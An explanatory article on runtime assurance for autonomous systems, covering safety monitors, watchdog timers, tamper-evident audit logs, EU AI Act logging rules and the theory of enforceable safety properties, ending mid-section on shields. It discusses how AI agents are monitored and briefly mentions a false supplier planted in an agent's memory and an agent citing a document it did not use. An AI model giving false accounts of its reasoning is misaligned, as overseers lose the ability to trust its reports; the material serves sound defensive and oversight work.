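# Runtime assurance for autonomous systems: safety monitors, anomaly detection and audit logs

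## What runtime assurance is and what it is made of

Runtime assurance is the practice of checking an autonomous system while it operates and stepping in before it does harm. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a share-trading program. Engineers use runtime assurance when the primary controller, the component that normally chooses the actions, is so complex or relies so heavily on machine learning that nobody can show beforehand that it will always act safely. They run the controller alongside a simpler mechanism that can overrule it.

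*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes that mechanism as a filter. It passes safe commands from the primary controller unchanged and replaces or alters unsafe ones. The filter needs no information about how the primary controller chooses its commands, so that controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot. The paper lists applications in road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms.

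### Why testing and proof leave a gap

Before release, a developer can try to show that a controller is safe by testing it or by proving properties of it. Tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, and rare failures take an enormous number of runs to appear. In commercial aviation, a failure is "extremely improbable" if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour. One aircraft flying continuously would take about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so even a few million hours without an accident are too few to show that a system meets this standard.

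A proof can cover every run at once, but Leucker and Schallhart (2008) observe in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* that developers often prove things about a model of the system because the real implementation is too large to handle, and the implementation may behave slightly differently. Proofs also rely on assumptions about the environment, such as how much grip the road gives, which someone still has to check when the system runs. Model checking, which automates such proofs by enumerating the states that the system can reach, often fails because there are too many of them.

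Machine learning makes both problems worse. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots. Formal proof scales badly to networks of that size. It is also hard to state what to prove, because a safety requirement such as "keep clear of pedestrians" concerns objects and distances, while the network takes in pixels, and nobody knows how to write the rule in pixels. High benchmark scores for the network do not show that the whole vehicle stays within its limits, especially under distribution shift, when conditions differ from the training data. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a growing awareness among researchers that a fixed safety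 argument may go out of date as operating conditions change.

Runtime assurance checks the run in progress instead of all possible runs. This is usually easier to compute, as Leucker and Schallhart note, and it works on a system whose internals nobody can inspect. Engineers then have to verify the mechanism that overrules the primary controller, rather than the controller itself, and this mechanism has no performance goals to balance. According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying the mechanism does not get harder as the primary controller grows, and engineers do not have to start over when someone updates the controller.

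Runtime assurance should add to the confidence in a primary controller that already deserves some, and it does not justify installing just any controller. If a vehicle's primary controller kept steering toward obstacles, the vehicle would need emergency braking repeatedly, and the overruling mechanism could fail each time.

### The parts, in two examples

One example of an autonomous system is a delivery vehicle driving at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) with an obstacle ahead in its lane. Its primary controller is a neural network that turns camera images into steering and speed commands. Another example is a software assistant in a company's accounts department that reads incoming invoices and can send payments from the company's account. Its primary controller is a large language model, which chooses the next action at each step.

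Each run of one of these systems produces a trace, which is the sequence of its states or actions in time order. The vehicle's trace might record its position, its speed, the measured distance to the obstacle and the current command, many times a second. The assistant's trace lists its actions, such as "opened invoice", "looked up supplier" and "requested payment", with the amounts and payees. During a run, only the beginning of the trace exists, so any judgement made in time to help must be based on that part.

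A monitor is a component that evaluates the trace against a criterion while the system runs. Leucker and Schallhart define it a little more broadly, as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict", which includes programs that read stored traces after a run. They call this offline monitoring, and monitoring of the current run online monitoring. Offline monitoring can explain an accident or improve the next version, but it comes too late to affect the run it examines. The verdict can be a yes or no, or a probability that the run satisfies the criterion.

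The backup controller is a simpler component that takes over to keep the system safe. In the vehicle, it could be a short routine that brakes hard in a straight line. This routine doesn't have to deliver parcels, so it can be simple enough to verify. For the assistant, it could be a few lines of code that refuse all further payments and pass the open invoices to a person. Engineers use the term Simplex architecture for a design in which a monitor switches between the main and backup controllers.

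The switch to a backup controller has to happen while the backup can still prevent the failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. A monitor that only checked for collisions would find nothing wrong, but no backup controller could prevent the crash.

### Five functions, and what happens when some are missing

A complete arrangement performs five functions, and each depends on the ones before it.

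| Function | What happens | Delivery vehicle | Payment assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The system captures its states and actions | Speed, position, distance to the obstacle | Invoices read, payments requested |
| Evaluate | A monitor compares the trace with a criterion | Can the vehicle still stop short of the obstacle? | Is this supplier on the company's list, and is the amount within the limit? |
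| Raise an alarm | The verdict goes out as a signal that calls for a response | Signal to the backup controller and to a remote operator | Message to the accounts staff and a hold on the payment |
| Intervene | A person or component changes what the system does | The backup controller brakes | The payment software refuses the transfer |
| Reach a safe state | The system settles where it can remain with acceptably low risk | Standing still, clear of traffic | No payment under way, account locked until someone has looked |

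Leucker proposed a similar stack for safety-critical software in the magazine ERCIM News. A logging layer feeds a monitoring layer, which sends alarms to a diagnosis layer, and the diagnosis guides recovery. He included diagnosis because detecting a fault does not reveal its cause. For example, a program that breaks a communication protocol may be using an old version of it, in which case the remedy is to switch the other side to that version. Diagnosis is valuable when there is time for it, but a vehicle about to hit something has to brake before anybody works out which sensor was wrong, so diagnosis is not among the five.

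Many real systems have only the upper part of the table. They only record, so evaluation depends on someone happening to look. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the stock market in about 45 minutes, after a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The firm lost more than $460 million. The US securities regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013) finds that senior staff could see the positions growing on the firm's main risk screen. But the screen did not show the account limits, so viewers had to remember them, and it generated no automated alerts. It also had no link to the software that entered the orders.

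The same morning also provides an example of evaluation without an alarm. More than an hour before the market opened, another of Knight's systems had detected an error caused by the botched installation. Before the opening, it sent 97 automated e-mails naming the error to a group of staff. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so nobody had a duty to act on them, and staff generally did not read them on arrival. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedure for halting the order router when the router behaved abnormally.

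In a car, the same gap is a matter of seconds. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the street. The software determined that emergency braking was necessary 1.3 seconds before impact, according to Fortune's (2018) summary of the preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic behaviour and relied on the person behind the wheel, but the NTSB wrote that the system "is not designed to alert the operator".

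The NTSB's later findings changed some of this. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reports that the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised an emergency only at 1.2 seconds, because the software kept changing its classification of her. For more than four seconds, she was in the trace but the software's evaluation of it was wrong. The article *Blind Spot* adds that the car did start to slow gradually, and that the software alerted the driver about a second after the 1.2-second mark. This corrects the statement that there was no alert, but the alert came only about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the driver to act.

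A timely alarm helps only if someone can respond to it. Hobbs and colleagues open with a training flight over Arizona in May 2016, in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, flying nearby, shouted three times over the radio for him to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which had entered service less than two years earlier, saved him by rolling the wings level and pulling the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The payment assistant can fail in the same way if a warning about a suspicious transfer goes to an accounts clerk at three in the morning, because the money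 may be gone before the clerk sees it.

A safety intervention can fail if the system does not stay in the safe state. Jack Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded computers, was present when a gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays malfunctioned. The code crashed, and the safety circuit correctly closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source. But the crashed program was still executing something, and it reopened the shutter while an executive had his head in the path of the beam.

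### The watchdog timer

That safety circuit was a watchdog timer, the simplest device that performs all five functions. A watchdog timer is a counter, usually in hardware, that runs down from a starting value towards zero. Each time the software completes a round of its work, it sets the counter back to the starting value. Suppose a program has to send new settings to a motor at least every five milliseconds. Engineers pick a starting value that takes five milliseconds to run down, so the counter never reaches zero as long as the program keeps its schedule. If the program hangs, perhaps in an endless loop while reading a sensor, the counter runs down to zero and the timer sends a signal to the processor's reset line, which restarts the processor.

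The record here is a single number, the time left on a countdown that restarts at each sign of life, and the evaluation checks whether it has reached zero. The alarm is the reset signal, which goes straight to the processor without human involvement, so the intervention follows almost at once. The safe state is the state in which the system starts up, provided its designers have made that state safe. A restart takes time, and a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second should not be without control while its computer boots. Some designs therefore use two timers. When the first runs out, it forces the motors and other outputs into safe settings, and the second resets the computer if the fault persists.

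*Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011) uses the spacecraft Clementine to show what can happen without a watchdog timer. On 7 May 1994, after Clementine had spent two months mapping the moon, its processor locked up, apparently after a software crash, and fired thrusters that it should never have turned on. The designers had foreseen runaway thrusters and written a time limit into the software, but the limit stopped working when the software crashed. The processor had a built-in watchdog timer, which the project left unused over the objections of the lead software designer. Controllers on the ground sent software resets for 20 minutes before a hardware reset worked. By then almost all the fuel was gone, and the spacecraft could no longer make its planned visit to an asteroid. Ganssle contrasts this with the Mars mission Pathfinder, whose watchdog timer rescued it when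 its software hung. The Clementine team doubted, however, whether a simple watchdog timer would have caught Clementine's failure.

Ganssle concludes that a watchdog timer must be independent of the system it protects. It should have its own clock, since the processor's clock may fail, and the software should not be able to reprogram the timer. He also warns that a crash may stop every task except the one that resets the timer's counter. Designers can make this less likely by having the software reset the counter only after it has completed several unrelated tasks. Some timers accept the reset signal only within a narrow time window, so a program that runs too fast or too slowly triggers them.

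All these refinements test whether the program is still running properly, not whether its actions are safe. The delivery vehicle's software can complete every cycle on schedule, pass each internal check and reset the counter on time while its network misclassifies the obstacle as a shadow and holds the speed at 20 metres per second. A watchdog timer has no input for speed or distance, so it will not trigger before the crash. The Tempe car is a real example. The NTSB's preliminary report, as quoted by KQED, found that the self-driving system was operating normally at the time, with "no faults or diagnostic messages".

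To catch such a failure, a monitor needs a criterion about the vehicle and the road, and the measurements to check it. The criterion is usually a safety invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment of a run. For the vehicle, it could be that the distance to the obstacle always exceeds the stopping distance, and for the assistant, that the day's payments never total more than the company has authorised. An invariant watchdog is a monitor that repeatedly checks such a condition and triggers a response when the condition fails or is about to fail. It responds automatically, like a watchdog timer, but the software cannot satisfy it just by being on time.

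## What an audit log records and what it is for

An audit log is a durable record of what a system did, kept for later examination. Suppose the payment assistant sends €905 to a supplier that does not exist, and an accountant notices three weeks later. Running the language model again may not show what happened, because it may choose differently the second time. With a log, the company can see which invoice the assistant opened, what the supplier lookup returned and which account it paid. The log can also help settle who is responsible for the loss, for instance if it shows that a clerk approved the false supplier the day before. Developers can also use the log to turn the failure into a test for the next version.

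An audit log is used after the event, which distinguishes it from other data that the same software produces. Telemetry is the stream of measurements, such as the delivery vehicle's battery charge, that operators use to follow a system's present condition. Operators often average it and soon discard it, because they don't need old readings in such detail. A debugging trace is detailed output that developers switch on to locate a fault, and they may change its format with every release. An alarm has to reach someone who can respond immediately, whereas an audit log can be useful even if nobody reads it for years. A single emergency stop by the vehicle can appear in the telemetry, a debugging trace, an alarm and the audit log.

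### What makes a log usable as evidence

A log is complete if every event of a stated kind leaves an entry. The payment log must record every transfer for a missing entry to show that the assistant did not make the transfer. The log should also include refused and failed actions, because ten refused transfers just before a successful one suggest that something was probing for the limit.

The entries also need a common time. Each computer in a vehicle stamps its entries with its own clock. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels six metres in 0.3 seconds, and if the camera's and brake's clocks differ by that much, an investigator could wrongly conclude that the brakes came on before the camera detected the obstacle. Engineers therefore synchronise the clocks to one reference.

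An entry that reads "paid €905" is of little use without context such as the payee, the software version, the document that prompted the payment and anyone who approved it. The approver is easy to leave out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures in work shared between people and AI come from breakdowns in delegation or oversight, which a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not capture.

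Logs have to be kept for longer than it takes someone to notice a problem. If the company deletes its logs after two weeks, the accountant's discovery in the third week comes too late. Keeping them longer takes more storage and means holding personal data for longer.

Finally, readers need to be able to tell whether anyone has altered the log, because the party that holds it often has the most to lose from its contents. A log that makes alterations detectable, even if it can't prevent them, is called tamper-evident.

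### A hash chain in three entries

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function computes a short fingerprint from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives it too. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry together with the fingerprint before it:

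h₍ₙ₎ = H(h₍ₙ₋₁₎, entryₙ)

This is easy to check by hand with a toy function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the payment amount and keeps the last three digits. The starting fingerprint is 0.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €412 | 0 × 7 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2 | €905 | 412 × 7 + 905 = 3,789 | 789 |
| 3 | €250 | 789 × 7 + 250 = 5,773 | 773 |

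Suppose an outside auditor writes down the last fingerprint, 773. Someone at the company later changes the second payment from €905 to €95. The second fingerprint becomes 979 and the third becomes 103, so the log no longer matches the auditor's note. The toy function is too weak for real use, because changing €905 to €1,905 would leave every fingerprint unchanged. With SHA-256, there is no known shortcut for finding a change that leaves the fingerprints the same.

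The protection depends on the auditor's copy. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can change the second entry and recompute everything after it, leaving the log consistent. The company therefore has to give the latest fingerprint to someone else at regular intervals, and any entries written since it last did so are unprotected.

A hash chain cannot prove that the software recorded every event or that the entries are true. If the assistant had paid the €905 without writing an entry, the log would contain only the payments of €412 and €250, with the fingerprints 412 and 134. The chain would be consistent, and an auditor who received 134 would have no reason to suspect anything. To find an omission, the auditor needs a second source, in this case the bank's statement. The company can also make omissions harder by having the payment software refuse any transfer that arrives without proof of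 a log entry, though the entry might still misstate what the payment was for.

### Recorders in aircraft, cars and software

The flight data recorder, the oldest of the recorders in common use, stores physical measurements from an aircraft at fixed rates, including altitude, airspeed, engine settings and control positions. US rules list 88 such parameters for airliners built since August 2002. The recorder holds at least the last 25 hours of operation in a casing that can survive impact, fire and immersion. Investigators can learn a lot from these measurements alone because they know how an aircraft should respond to its controls. They use the separate cockpit voice recorder to help work out what the crew intended.

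UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver steering. It requires a "data storage system for automated driving", which records events rather than measurements. An entry is made when the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, suffers a severe failure or detects a collision. Each entry gives the type of event, the reason for it, the date and the time to the second. The main purpose is to establish whether the driver or the driving system was in control. The entries would not explain a crash like the one in Tempe, where the software repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian over a few seconds, because they contain neither images nor distances. The regulation requires protection against manipulation and leaves the availability of the data to national law. A note in it equates six months of use with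 about 2,500 time stamps.

No such settled list exists for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, lists things to record, including an agent's instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tool calls and their results, its memory reads and writes, and its messages to other agents.

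| Recorder | What it stores | How long | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Measurements at fixed rates | At least the last 25 hours of operation | Reconstructing how the aircraft moved and responded |
| Storage system under UN Regulation No. 157 | Time-stamped events | Subject to national law; about six months of use as a guide | Establishing who or what was driving |
| Execution log of an AI agent | Instructions, tool calls, results, messages | The operator's choice, unless a law sets a minimum | Tracing an action back through the steps before it |

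Tracing an agent's action back to its cause is harder than the table suggests. No laws of motion connect a supplier lookup to the payment after it, and the order of two entries does not show that one led to the other. Wang and colleagues therefore represent a run as a graph of its steps, the information those steps used or produced, and the links between them. They call this graph execution provenance and grade its links by origin. The software around the model can record a link directly, for example that a payment call used a particular account number. This is an instrumented link, and anyone can reproduce it from the log. A person or another model has to infer afterwards whether the supplier lookup changed the decision to pay, for instance by running the agent again without the lookup. The weakest links are those the agent declares itself, such as "I paid because the invoice matched the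 order". A model may cite a document it did not use, so further evidence is needed to show that its stated reasoning produced the action.

One step can also cause another without justifying it. If someone has planted a false supplier in the assistant's memory, that entry causes the payment but does not justify it. A log that records only which steps influenced which would not distinguish this payment from a proper one.

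Wang and colleagues also ask how well each trace resists later changes. A trace may be only logged, tamper-evident, or attested, which generally means that trusted hardware or an outside party confirms its origin. They found no mention of tamper evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed. A reader of such a trace has to trust whoever holds it. They caution that the survey, which grew by following citations from 15 starting works, is not exhaustive, and many of its unrefereed preprints cover observability and provenance. Developers could add hash chains without waiting for new research, because hash chains are well understood and require little computation.

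Cost is a harder obstacle to overcome in keeping a complete log. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. It argues that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, but gives no cost figure. Even a bank willing to pay would lack some of the data, because other companies hold it and do not share it. This also weakens a hash chain, since each company can protect only its own part of the record.

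Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less for low-risk agents and more for agents that do work such as compliance checks on loans. They point to network security, where engineers may log one data packet in a thousand. Sampling works well for estimating traffic volume, but a sampled audit log of payments would most likely miss the transfer in question. A bank could record fewer of an agent's reasoning steps and still log every action that moves money. They also call for a shared trace format that covers the model, the tools and the data accessed, with rules on privacy and access from the start.

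### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging in "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring and AI used as a safety component in certain products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, gives the current wording. Under Article 12, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The provider, who develops the system, must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months (Article 19), and so must the deployer, the organisation that uses it (Article 26(6)). Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period.

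None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant start date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

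Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not apply to the part of Annex I that covers road vehicles and aircraft, so the delivery vehicle's logging duties come from vehicle law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same part, but it requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. An assistant that only pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside the high-risk category.

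Article 12 requires that a system be able to log events relevant to "identifying situations" in which it may present a risk. It does not require the system to identify those situations, and it sets no time limit for anyone else to do so, so a system that kept a faultless log and raised no alarm could comply. The article's other stated purposes for logging are the provider's monitoring of products after sale and the deployer's monitoring of operation.

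Other articles come closer to live detection. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to monitor the system "in view of detecting and addressing anomalies" and halt it in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor the system's operation and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. These provisions rely on human oversight in proportion to the risk, and they do not prescribe an automatic detector or a maximum detection delay. Srikumar and Nguyen object that regulators thereby assume companies have monitoring tools that most of them lack.

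Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and their delay was one reason for the postponement. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, while its European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. The project entry *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, gives the international standard a 2026 designation but still labels the European version a final draft.

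The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 called for log entries during routine operation, during automated performance or safety checks, and when people intervene, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE. An error entry would include the failed operation, any retries and the recovery steps. The draft offers a sample data structure but requires no fixed format, so it would not by itself produce the shared format that Srikumar and Nguyen want. It specifies what to record when a safety check runs, but the developer still has to decide which condition the check should test.

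## Safety invariants: what a monitor can check and enforce

A running monitor observes only the trace so far, so it can report a violation only if that part of the trace proves one, whatever happens next. For some sensible requirements, no partial trace can prove a violation.

Suppose the company considers two rules for how the payment assistant handles supplier queries. The first requires it to answer every query eventually, and the second requires it to answer within five seconds. If a query is still unanswered after an hour, the assistant has broken the second rule, and a monitor could have reported this as soon as the five seconds were up. The assistant has not broken the first rule, because it could still answer later. However long the supplier waits, a monitor for the first rule will have no violation to report.

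### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists call the five-second rule a safety property and the open-ended rule a liveness property. Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually does. Safety already had a formal definition when *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave one for liveness. The paper represents a run as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set of runs that comply with it.

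A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. With σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ:

if σ ∉ P, then for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

A run violates a safety invariant at an identifiable point, so there is a definite moment to raise an alarm. The run up to and including that point is called a bad prefix, because nothing that happens later can make the run compliant. If a vehicle must always stay at least 2 metres from the object ahead and the gap shrinks to 1.8, backing off afterwards does not undo the violation.

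P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P. However badly a run has gone so far, it could still comply, so a liveness property has no bad prefixes. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, which a run violates in this case by waiting more than five seconds, but someone has to choose the deadline.

A safety invariant is the simplest kind of safety property because a single state is enough to violate it. Other safety properties depend on the order of events. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor for this rule has to record whether the program has read a file. If the state includes that record, the rule becomes an invariant.

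Many requirements combine safety and liveness properties. For example, a rule might forbid the assistant to pay an invoice until a clerk approves it, which is a safety property, and also require the clerk to approve it eventually, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so engineers can in principle split any requirement this way, monitor the safety part as it stands and give the liveness part a deadline.

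### Three verdicts

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use three verdicts, because calling an unfinished run either compliant or non-compliant could turn out to be wrong. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run complies with the rule, "violated" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A beginning of a run that gets the verdict "satisfied" is called a good prefix. The rules are formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not".

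Bauer and colleagues also give a procedure that turns a formula into a monitor, a machine that moves from state to state as events arrive. The machine is as small as possible and reaches each verdict as early as possible. For the approval rule, it starts in a waiting state, and the verdict remains inconclusive while the assistant opens an invoice and looks up the supplier. If the clerk then approves, the verdict becomes "satisfied", and if the assistant pays first, it becomes "violated". Either verdict is final because, as *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) explains, the machine has entered a state that it cannot leave.

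Which verdicts are possible depends on the rule.

| Rule | "Violated" | "Satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is always at least 2 metres | When the gap first falls below 2 metres | Never |
| Every query gets an answer within five seconds | When a query has waited longer than that | Never |
| No payment until approval, and approval comes | When a payment comes first | When approval comes first |
| This one query eventually gets an answer | Never | When the answer arrives |
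| Every query eventually gets an answer | Never | Never |

If a vehicle has kept its distance for ten years, a monitor checking the gap rule still returns "inconclusive", because the vehicle could break the rule in the next second. For a safety invariant, "inconclusive" means "no violation so far".

A monitor is useless for the last rule in the table because it can never reach a final verdict. Researchers call the beginning of a trace an ugly prefix if no continuation can lead to a final verdict, and for this rule even the empty trace is an ugly prefix. Under Bauer and colleagues' definition, a property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. While the approval rule is waiting, the trace so far is not an ugly prefix, because the next event may produce a final verdict. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) makes this point with a rule of the same "until" form.

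A property can be monitorable even if a monitor can't detect every violation of it. The rule about a single query is monitorable, although no monitor will ever report a violation of it. Combining the gap rule with the rule that every query eventually gets an answer also gives a monitorable property, because a violation of the gap rule always remains possible, but the monitor would never detect an ignored supplier. For runtime assurance, it is more useful to ask whether a property is a safety property, meaning that every violation has a bad prefix.

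Monitorability has several competing definitions, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) arranges a number of the classes they define in a hierarchy. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a variant with four verdicts, in which "presumably true" and "presumably false" replace "inconclusive". A monitor for the last rule in the table could report "presumably false" while a query is open and "presumably true" otherwise. This gives an operator more information, but the verdict can change with every message, so it is a poor trigger for an irreversible response.

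### How close the run came

None of these verdicts distinguishes a gap of 2.01 metres from a gap of 50 metres. Signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to measured quantities such as speed and distance, adds a number called the robustness value. It is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much.

For a comparison such as "the gap is at least 2 metres", the robustness value is the gap minus 2 metres. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

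Suppose the vehicle records five gaps, and the rule is that the gap is always at least 2 metres.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in metres | 9 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Gap minus 2 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

The smallest value in the bottom row is 0.4, so the recorded run satisfies the rule with a margin of 0.4 metres. If the sensor is accurate only to within 0.5 metres, the true gap at the fourth reading was between 1.9 and 2.9 metres. The true margin over the five readings was therefore between −0.1 and 0.9 metres, and nobody can tell from these data whether the vehicle kept the rule. With a sensor accurate to within 0.3 metres, the rule certainly held at all five readings. It may still have failed between two of them, so engineers have to take readings often enough or require a larger margin.

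The robustness value measures the distance from a violation, not the time left before one. A margin of 0.4 metres is comfortable for a vehicle creeping into a parking space, but a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second can cover it in a fiftieth of a second. When a rule combines different quantities, such as a gap in metres and a speed in metres per second, the calculation takes the smaller of the two margins. Engineers have to put both on a common scale first, and their choice of scale affects the result.

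### Enforcing a rule by halting the program

If a system must keep a gap of at least 2 metres, a monitor can check this rule by reporting any smaller gap. To enforce the rule, the monitor must be able to change the system's behaviour before the gap falls below 2 metres.

Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and enforce a rule only by halting the program when its next step would break the rule, as firewalls and many operating-system access controls do. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It observes a single run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. It has no access to future steps, so it must halt a program that is about to break the rule, even if later steps might have put things right. It must also halt the program after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

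A ban on leaking a secret fails the condition that a monitor can judge each run on its own. Whether an output reveals the secret depends on what the output would have been with a different secret, and the monitor never sees that run.

Halting a system does not enforce every safety property, though. A monitor can check the five-second rule, but if it stops the assistant, time keeps passing and the supplier still gets no answer. Schneider makes this point with a limit on how long a user may have to wait for a resource. A halting monitor cannot enforce the limit if it is measured in seconds, but it can if the limit is counted in program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps. Halting cannot enforce the vehicle's gap either, because a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second keeps rolling after its software stops.

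Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory by separating actions that the monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In the vehicle, the monitor can overrule an acceleration command, but it can only observe the passing of time or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Whether a rule is enforceable therefore depends on the monitor's powers as well as on the rule. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) replaces this two-way division with a range of levels of control.

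Halting can also satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. In another of Schneider's examples, the only thing a seller's program may do after a customer pays is deliver. If the program takes the money and stops, it has followed the rule. A stronger rule, that payment guarantees delivery, is not a safety property, and no monitor of this kind can enforce it.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

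In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can do more than halt a program. They required enforcement to be sound and transparent. Soundness means that all of a run's observable behavior obeys the rule. Transparency means that the monitor does not change the effect of a run that already obeys the rule. This second requirement excludes monitors that achieve soundness trivially, such as one that enforces a payment limit by refusing every payment.

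An edit automaton is a monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate it with a program that shops at a market, where whoever takes apples must also pay for them. When the program takes five apples, a monitor that can only halt it must either allow the action, which is not sound because payment may never come, or halt the program, which is not transparent because payment might have been the next action. An edit automaton suppresses the taking and waits. If the program then pays for five apples, the monitor releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and the program does not get the apples.

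Databases treat transactions similarly, carrying out all of a transaction or none of it. If every run eventually ends, the technique works for any rule that can be checked on a finished run. The monitor holds actions back until the run so far complies with the rule, then releases them.

An edit automaton can enforce more properties than a monitor that can only halt because it can delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues also considered monitors that must pass on each action of a compliant run before examining the next. If the program may attempt any actions in any order, an edit automaton under this restriction enforces exactly the safety properties, the same as a monitor that can only halt. The restriction is realistic for a program that needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. It also applies to the vehicle, because delaying a steering command by a second changes its effect.

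*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows a further limit for programs that may run forever. Holding actions back works if a compliant run keeps reaching points where everything so far complies. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It can comply by always opening the next file before closing the previous one, but then some file is always open, so the monitor would hold back every action forever.

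The same technique can enforce some liveness properties, but only in a limited sense. One example in the 2005 paper is a rule that a program that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. The monitor withholds all actions until the program performs the audit. If it never does, no actions take effect, and the rule is still satisfied because it allows a run with no actions. The monitor therefore prevents unaudited work but doesn't ensure that the audit happens.

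A monitor that holds an action back must also simulate it, so that the program continues as if the action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that the monitor cannot do this for an e-mail if the program needs the reply. This restriction matters greatly for AI agents, whose actions are often irreversible.

### Shields for learned controllers

To enforce the gap rule, a monitor has to block every action that would make a violation unavoidable, even when the gap is well above 2 metres.

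A shield relies on a list of safe actions, worked out in advance. It was developed for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward and may try dangerous ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) describes two places to put the shield. It can sit before the controller and supply a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the controller and replace the chosen action if and only if that action is unsafe.

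The calculation is easy to follow in a simplified version of the vehicle. The gap to the object ahead is a whole number of metres, and the speed is a whole number of metres per step. At each step, the controller raises the speed by one, holds it or lowers it by one, and the vehicle then moves forward at the new speed. The object stands still, and the gap must never fall below 2 metres.

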